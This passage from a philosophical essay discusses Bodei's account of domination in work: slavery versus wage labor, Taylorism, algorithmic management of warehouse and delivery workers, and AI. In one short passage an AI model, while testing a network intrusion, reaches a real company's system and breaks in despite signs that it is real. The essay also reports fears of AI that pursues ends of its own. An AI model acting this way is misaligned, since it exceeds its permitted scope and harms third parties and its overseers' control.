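Workers who own their machines have no boss, but they still face the competition that makes Bodei's master faceless. Bodei mentions a modern hope that ownership will free them. Baccelli (2020), in *Libertà nel lavoro e lavoro asservito*, cites the passage, in which Adrian Bowyer, who started an open-source project for 3D printers in 2005, predicts that they will let the proletariat take back the means of production. Someone who owns a printer at home still has to sell what he prints, in competition with firms that have bigger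 machines. Many of the hand-loom weavers had worked at home on their own looms, and that did not save them.

### The slave and the wage worker

Bodei deliberately compares slavery with factory work by placing his chapter on American plantations between the two on industry. According to the synopsis, a slave had at least a slight chance to slow down and could rely on being kept alive. The wage worker is legally free, but he has to keep up with the machine, and nobody is obliged to feed him. His own needs, as inflexible as any master, force him to go to the mill every morning. The synopsis calls his situation worse than the slave's, "if one can say so".

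One probably can't. An owner had a financial reason to keep a slave alive, but enslaved infants in the United States died at roughly twice the rate of white infants. On cotton plantations, overseers weighed each person's pickings at the end of the day and often whipped those who fell short, which left little room for working slowly.

A deeper objection is that owning a person differs in kind from hiring one, regardless of which one lives more comfortably. Baccelli notes that conditions varied widely among slaves in classical Athens and were deadly in the mines, but that all slaves were property that could be bought and sold. A slaveholder in the American South could sell a woman's children, who were slaves because she was. A mill owner could dismiss a woman who worked for him, which might be a disaster for her, but she could also leave. After escaping from slavery in Maryland, Frederick Douglass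 found work loading oil onto a ship in New Bedford, Massachusetts. He wrote, "I was now my own master," even though the work was dirty and hard.

Defenders of slavery also compared slaves with wage workers. The Virginian George Fitzhugh argued in the 1850s that slaves lived better than English factory hands because their masters fed them in sickness and old age. Senator James Henry Hammond of South Carolina told northerners in 1858 that their hired workers were essentially slaves, except that southern slaves were "hired for life". Ranking slavery and wage labor by security of food supports these defenses of slavery.

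Fitzhugh used the comparison to excuse slavery, but that doesn't make it false, and Marx used it to condemn both systems. Marx also recognized the legal difference between the two. As Baccelli explains, the worker in *Capital* owns his labor-power, his capacity to work, and sells it for limited periods. He becomes subject to another person because he has nothing else to live on and someone else owns the means of production. He can leave any particular employer, but unless he has land or savings, he must work for someone.

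For some people in the factories, even the legal difference between worker and slave was small. Marx cites a newspaper advertisement for 12 to 20 young persons "not younger than what can pass for 13 years". The advertisement specified this age because children under 13 could legally work only six hours a day. The children's labor had been sold by their parents rather than by the children themselves, and Marx says that the father had become a slave dealer.

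In reply, Baccelli cites Kevin Bales, who studies modern slavery and estimated in 1999 that 27 million people were slaves, although no country any longer recognized legal ownership of human beings. Bales defines slavery as control over a person's life, backed by coercion, for economic exploitation. If he is right, legal ownership can't be all that separates slaves from other workers. But his definition excludes an ordinary adult mill worker, whom nobody would beat or lock up for quitting.

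Bodei's introduction supports a more modest comparison between wage labor and slavery. He calls slavery the most rigid and absolute form of unequal power, which implies that other forms are less absolute. The term "wage slavery" accurately describes the working day, when the worker serves purposes he did not choose at a speed he did not set, but it is misleading about the rest of his life and his power to change his position. Wage workers eventually won unions, votes and shorter hours, partly because they were legally free to organize, or could win that freedom without overturning the whole system. Slaves could change their position only by escaping slavery or ending it.

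### Buying a way out

The title of chapter 9 refers to remedies for the dark side of the Industrial Revolution, and its last section is called "The solution of consumerism". An example in *Capital* illustrates the problem. A carpet manufacturer employs 100 workers at £30 a year each, dismisses half of them and uses the £1,500 he saves to buy a machine. The dismissed workers used to spend that money on food and clothes, so the makers of food and clothes lose customers and may dismiss workers too. Meanwhile, factories produce more goods than ever. If employers pay their remaining workers enough to buy those goods, these workers replace the lost customers.

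The remedy worked to a considerable extent, although, as Baccelli notes, workers also had to fight for shorter hours and social insurance. Bodei seems unimpressed. Arces reports that Bodei links consumerism closely to industrial society, and industrial society to new forms of dependence and exploitation. In the synopsis, consumerism even ends the drive toward freedom. That is too harsh on people who had known hunger. Savings let a family hold out through a strike, which it can't do on 2½ pence a day. But a worker who can afford what he makes still has no say in how he makes it, and if he buys on credit he may find it harder to quit.

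Marx thought capitalist industry was necessary because it brought workers together, applied science to production and reduced the labor that society needs, but he also thought it would pass. Bodei calls the section after the one on the faceless master "Transitory necessity". Marx wanted more for workers than a larger share of the goods. In a sentence Baccelli quotes, Bodei describes Marx's deepest aim as reclaiming for labor the *logos* that is now "separate and hostile" to it. Workers who owned the factories in common could decide what to make and have the time saved by machines for themselves.

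Friedrich Engels, Marx's closest collaborator, argues in "On Authority", an essay written in 1872, that the automatic machinery of a big factory is "much more despotic" than small capitalists have ever been. Everyone has to start, stop and keep pace with the engine, whoever owns it. If so, part of the worker's subjection comes from the machinery itself and would remain after a revolution.

Engels is right that a hundred people working from one drive shaft can't each choose their own speed, but they could choose one together. The factory inspector Leonard Horner explained that mill owners looked for the highest speed that would not wear out the machines too quickly, spoil the cloth or demand more than the workers could sustain day after day. Workers who owned the mill might well run the same engine more slowly and accept less cloth. They would still have to follow the machine, but at a speed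 they had chosen, provided they understood the machine well enough to set its speed.

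## From the assembly line to machines that decide

Workers who want to set a machine's speed themselves need to know how it behaves at different speeds. Around 1880 a skilled machinist had this knowledge. He used the color of the chips, the sound of the tool and his memory of earlier jobs to decide how fast to turn the steel on his lathe and how deep to cut. His employer could tell him to work harder, but could not easily tell him how, or check whether he was already working as fast as the steel allowed.

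According to the synopsis of *Dominio e sottomissione*, Bodei argues that knowledge and labor coincide in craft work. In the factory Marx described, the machine absorbed the worker's skill. Taylorism, which manages factory work by splitting it into timed movements, transferred workers' knowledge to managers, which reinforced "the chain of command over the workers".

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind the system, worked on the lathe problem for 26 years. He identified twelve variables that affect the best cutting speed, and his colleagues built slide rules that combined them. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he boasts that any good mechanic, even one who didn't understand mathematics, could now find the answer in under half a minute. The planning office could therefore work out the settings and send the machinist an instruction card.

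Taylor's method did not need a machine. At Bethlehem Steel in 1899, a laborer he calls Schmidt carried pig iron to railway cars while a man with a watch told him when to lift, when to walk and when to rest. By Taylor's account, which historians have found embellished, Schmidt moved nearly four times as much iron for about 60 percent more pay.

The French philosopher Simone Weil took leave from teaching to work in three factories in and near Paris in 1934 and 1935. Bodei uses her description of gestures repeated "at a cadence faster than thought", which leaves no room for reflection or even daydreaming. The description comes from a letter in which she blames what she calls the slavery of factory work on speed and orders. From clocking in to clocking out, she might receive any order at any moment and had to obey in silence. In her factories, machines and piece rates set the speed and foremen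 gave the orders, but software can now do both.

### Blind thoughts

A mechanic with a slide rule can get the right answer without knowing why it is right. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher G. W. Leibniz called this kind of reasoning "blind thought", in which people handle symbols without attending to what they stand for. The Florentine philosopher Giovanni Mari, in *Il lavoro e l’Intelligenza Artificiale generativa*, explains the idea with polygons. Mathematicians easily reason about a figure with a thousand sides, although nobody can picture one the way anyone can picture a pentagon. Similarly, someone who multiplies 365 by 24 to find the number of hours in a year doesn't have to imagine 8,760 hours, or even remember during the calculation that the digits stand for hours.

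Bodei stresses that a trained mind does this automatically, so an engineer can build the procedure into a machine. Manufacturers mechanized the pin maker's gestures once they were simple enough, and Leibniz did the same with a mental gesture. Between 1672 and 1694 he built a hand-cranked calculator that could add, subtract, multiply and divide. Bodei quotes his reason, that excellent men should not waste their time on the "servile labor of calculating" when any man of low condition could do it with a suitable machine.

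Computers extended this to symbols of every kind, although programmers still had to write the rules. Machines that learn from experience need fewer written rules. For example, a bank's loan officer used to judge whether an applicant would repay. A programmer could write down some of his rules, such as a minimum income, but a learning system extracts patterns from past loans that no officer had formulated, and the bank may decide on the loan by the system's score alone. In his introduction, Bodei describes this as a shift from machines that assist people to machines that can replace their "presence, intelligence and will".

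Mari thinks that generative AI is still blind in Leibniz's sense. It combines symbols statistically and has no consciousness in which to represent what they mean. People also think blindly, but they do it for a purpose they are aware of. Someone multiplying 365 by 24, for example, knows why she wants the number. According to Mari, putting blind thought into a machine permanently separates it from such awareness. The machine may then displace the worker, or take over only the drudgery and leave the worker freer to think.

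### The human being as an arm

In a passage Baccelli quotes, Bodei asks whether man will become merely "the *organon*, the 'arm'" of an artificial *logos* that is much better than he is at processing information and solving problems. The machine would also have a *bouletikon*, a capacity to make quick and precise decisions. Bodei takes these words from Aristotle, who calls the slave a living *organon* and says he entirely lacks the deliberative part of the soul. His question therefore puts the human in the slave's place and the machine in the place of the master who plans. Aristotle's self-moving shuttles would have made the weaver unnecessary, but in Bodei's scenario people still do the manual work while the machine does the thinking.

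Bodei also warns that people could become "stupid prostheses of intelligent machines". A prosthesis replaces a missing limb, and some warehouse workers come close to doing this for software. A worker wears a headset or carries a scanner, while the software chooses the next item, shelf and route and times how long he takes to get there. The company employs him because he can handle odd-shaped packages more cheaply than a robot can. Unlike Aristotle's natural slave, he is able to plan his work, but the software does it for him.

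In Marx's factory, the worker was an appendage of the machine, which set his pace while an overseer gave him orders. In the warehouse, one system sets the pace, gives the instructions and may also evaluate the result. Baccelli describes delivery platforms where an algorithm sets frantic delivery times and automatically excludes a rider who is too slow, even if he has gone offline because he died in an accident. He seems to be alluding to Sebastian Galassi, a young rider killed in Florence in October 2022. A foreman would have heard about the death, but the platform deactivated Galassi's account by automated message the next day.

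Following a machine's instructions does not by itself make someone its tool. A driver on vacation may take every turn her navigation app suggests, but she chose the destination and can stop to look at a lake. A courier with the same app chooses neither the destination nor the route, and may lose work if he deviates from it. If *logos* is knowledge of ends and means, the driver has left only some of the means to the app.

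Bodei would still worry about the driver. He asks whether constant exposure to blind thoughts that other people have already "formatted" will dull the mind, weaken the will and erode judgment. People who always follow the app may stop learning their way around. Their dependence is milder than the courier's, since nobody penalizes them for disobeying, but they may eventually be unable to tell when the app is wrong.

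Software that directs workers is already common. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, an OECD study by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates employees. In the United States, 90 percent of firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. The definition is broad, so the figures do not mean that most employees work like the man in the warehouse. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but some could not easily follow the tools' logic or tell who was accountable for the outcome. Taylor moved knowledge from the machinist to the manager, and some managers are now losing it too. The survey did not include workers, who might see the tools differently.

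### Machines with their own ends, or owners with secrets

Bodei has two fears about where this leads. One is that AI will become able to "transcend the ends that humans assign to it" and follow a logic of its own that people can no longer fathom. This fear combines having independent ends with being opaque, and the two need not occur together. The managers in the OECD survey who could not follow their software's logic had no reason to think it had ends of its own. A scheduling program can be completely opaque and still only draw up shifts.

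A machine can also get out of control without choosing new goals. Suppose a company tests an AI model by instructing it to break into a simulated network, but a technician has accidentally left the test computer connected to the internet. The model reaches a real company's system, ignores signs that the system is real, and breaks in.

Such a model would still be pursuing the task people had given it, but in a place where nobody wanted it to. Bodei's fear of machines that go beyond their assigned ends is too narrow to cover this case. A machine pursuing its assigned end can still do serious damage if it ignores the limits its makers took for granted.

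Bodei's other fear is that "the knowledge that gives power" will concentrate at the top of the social hierarchy, and he asks how society can prevent this. The synopsis mentions secret rules for processing huge amounts of data, held by a few people who are a danger to democracy. Such concentration continues what Taylor began, and it doesn't require a machine with a will. For example, a delivery platform with records of every fee each rider has accepted or refused could offer each one the lowest fee he is likely to take on a rainy day, while each rider would know only his own offer.

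The two fears call for different remedies. A law could make the platform disclose how it sets fees, which would help the riders. Disclosure would help much less with a system that even its owners don't understand. And if an AI followed its own ends, its owners would have lost control of it too. In the ordinary workplace, there is more evidence for the fear about concentrated knowledge, and Bodei's question about the human "arm" is more urgent there if one also asks whose machine it is.

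### What Bodei sets against the fears

Bodei thinks human beings still have some advantages over machines. They are better at relating to one another, express ideas and emotions in countless shades, and are creative. Paradoxically, their strength seems to lie in their "unpredictable ambiguity and imperfection". They also have consciousness, not only knowledge in the form of blind thoughts.

It is unclear how much this protects workers. Mari points out that the results of blind and conscious thought may not be noticeably different. An employer who buys advertising copy has no obvious reason to pay more because its author was conscious. Creativity is also a weaker defense than it was in 2019, now that machines produce original text, images and mathematics. Consciousness will not keep anybody in a job, though it gives a strong moral reason to care what happens to people.

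Bodei also proposes continuous education, so that people learn to work among intelligent devices instead of merely being directed by them. It would help the driver with the navigation app, and perhaps a manager who has to question a score. According to the synopsis, even this may not be enough given so much data. For example, education does not give a rider access to the platform's records.

The most hopeful counterweight is Bodei's thought experiment about machines that meet everyone's basic needs. Borsari explains that Bodei thinks reason has too often behaved like a fortress on constant alert for barbarians. With less to fear, it could become "hospitable" and take in those it used to exclude. Arces notes that Bodei presents the experiment as asymptotic, a limit that society can approach but never reach, but finds a barely veiled confidence in his insistence on it.

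The experiment leaves out who owns the machines. If one company supplied everyone's food, people would no longer have to fight over it, but they would have a reason to obey the company. People can be provided for and still be dominated, as slaves were. The experiment would reduce domination only if people had a secure right to what the machines produce, which depends on preventing the concentration of power that Bodei fears.

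### Forecasts of lost jobs, and the question of character

Bodei also considers a future with much less work. According to Baccelli, he cites forecasts that machines will replace from 5 to 47 percent of jobs. The higher figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013) by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated and used a statistical model to extend the results to 702. They concluded that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They estimated what technology could do, not how many people would lose their jobs.

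The lower figure probably goes back to the McKinsey Global Institute, which reported in 2017 that existing technology could fully automate fewer than 5 percent of occupations. But it also estimated that this technology could automate about half of the activities people are paid to do. The two percentages measure different things, so both could be right.

The United States has gained roughly 20 million jobs since 2013, so anyone who read the 47 percent as a forecast of mass unemployment within ten years was wrong. Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has also aged badly. They gave writers about a 4 percent chance of automation and restaurant cooks 96 percent. By contrast, a 2023 Goldman Sachs report that Mari cites put office, legal and engineering work among the most exposed to AI. It estimated that AI could replace 7 percent of American jobs and complement 63 percent. Machines became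 good at language before they became good at cooking, which makes Bodei's picture of a human arm attached to an artificial mind more plausible than it would have seemed in 2013.

Bodei asks what would happen to autonomy and personal identity if machines took over most work and "the hard discipline of shaping oneself through work" ended. He is thinking of Hegel and Goethe's model, in which a person grows by overcoming painful obstacles, each time rising a little above his former self. By removing those obstacles, machines could also take away the occasion to grow.

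Weil's letter tempers this worry. She wrote that a worker had to kill her soul for eight hours a day in front of her machine. Such work hardly forms character, so people would lose little of what Hegel valued if it disappeared. They can also meet resistance outside paid work, by raising a child or learning the violin, although giving up the violin doesn't let down an employer the way giving up an apprenticeship does. Baccelli adds that insecure work undermines character even while jobs remain, because people who can't count on the next contract find it hard to become autonomous and act with awareness in a complex world.

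### Freedom for some

Mari is more hopeful about the work that remains. In *Libertà nel lavoro* (2019), which Baccelli discusses at length, he studies the "smart factory", where people and networked machines constantly exchange information. Marx's architect pictured a building before it was built, but somebody still had to lay the bricks. In a smart factory, a worker can describe a part to the system and a 3D printer makes it. Mari compares this to what philosophers of language call a performative, an utterance that does what it describes, like "I promise". Such work no longer divides neatly into planning and carrying out, the division that Taylor enforced. Bodei had a similar hope for these machines. According to Arces, Bodei saw in them a tendency to end the separation between *logos* and making, and with it the Aristotelian model of a slave who merely submits.

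Mari's argument for freedom is partly economic. A company can order a worker to tighten a bolt every ten seconds, but not to have a good idea. If profit depends on creativity and responsibility, then too much digital surveillance destroys the source of the profit. Under the old industrial bargain, workers gave obedience in return for security. Mari proposes that they instead give active involvement in return for a right to realize themselves in their work. He says workers will lose freedom in the smart factory unless they organize, above all over whether training develops the whole person or only a set of skills.

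Baccelli finds this somewhat utopian. Mari's free worker has to share the company's values and aims, which may be an updated form of subordination. The bargain also seems to exclude delivery riders and other poorly paid workers, although they depend on digital platforms too. A platform needs a rider to arrive on time rather than to have good ideas, and it can measure punctuality cheaply, so Mari's economic limit on surveillance doesn't protect him. It may not protect the creative worker for long either, if machines begin to supply the good ideas.

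In his later chapter, Mari suggests that a worker in a sense no longer has labor-power to sell, because it is already in the machine, and that this could put the creative person back at the center of production. But such a worker may be what Marx called "unsaleable", and then nobody will pay him to be creative. Mari recognizes this danger and writes that if the machine commands the worker, the result will be a "non-work" comparable to slavery.

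Baccelli's larger objection draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she distinguishes labor, the endless effort of keeping the body alive, from making durable things and from acting with others in public. She holds that labor remains compulsory even when automation makes it less tiring, and that only using servants can remove its burden. Machines seem able to take the servants' place, but Baccelli fears that some people will enjoy free and creative work in smart factories while others do servile and dangerous work in warehouses, deliveries and the fields. Arendt's "regressive utopia", as he calls it, would then come true "with machines and with slaves".

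Baccelli shows convincingly that these kinds of work exist side by side, but it is harder to show that one requires the other. An engineer in a smart factory may order lunch through an app, and the rider who brings it may be unable to afford to refuse the job. Unless she fetches it herself, someone else has to bring it, and to that extent Arendt is right. But delivering lunch doesn't require the rider to be poor, closely watched and easy to dismiss. If he had a secure contract and a decent wage, her lunch would cost more, but she would be just as free at work.
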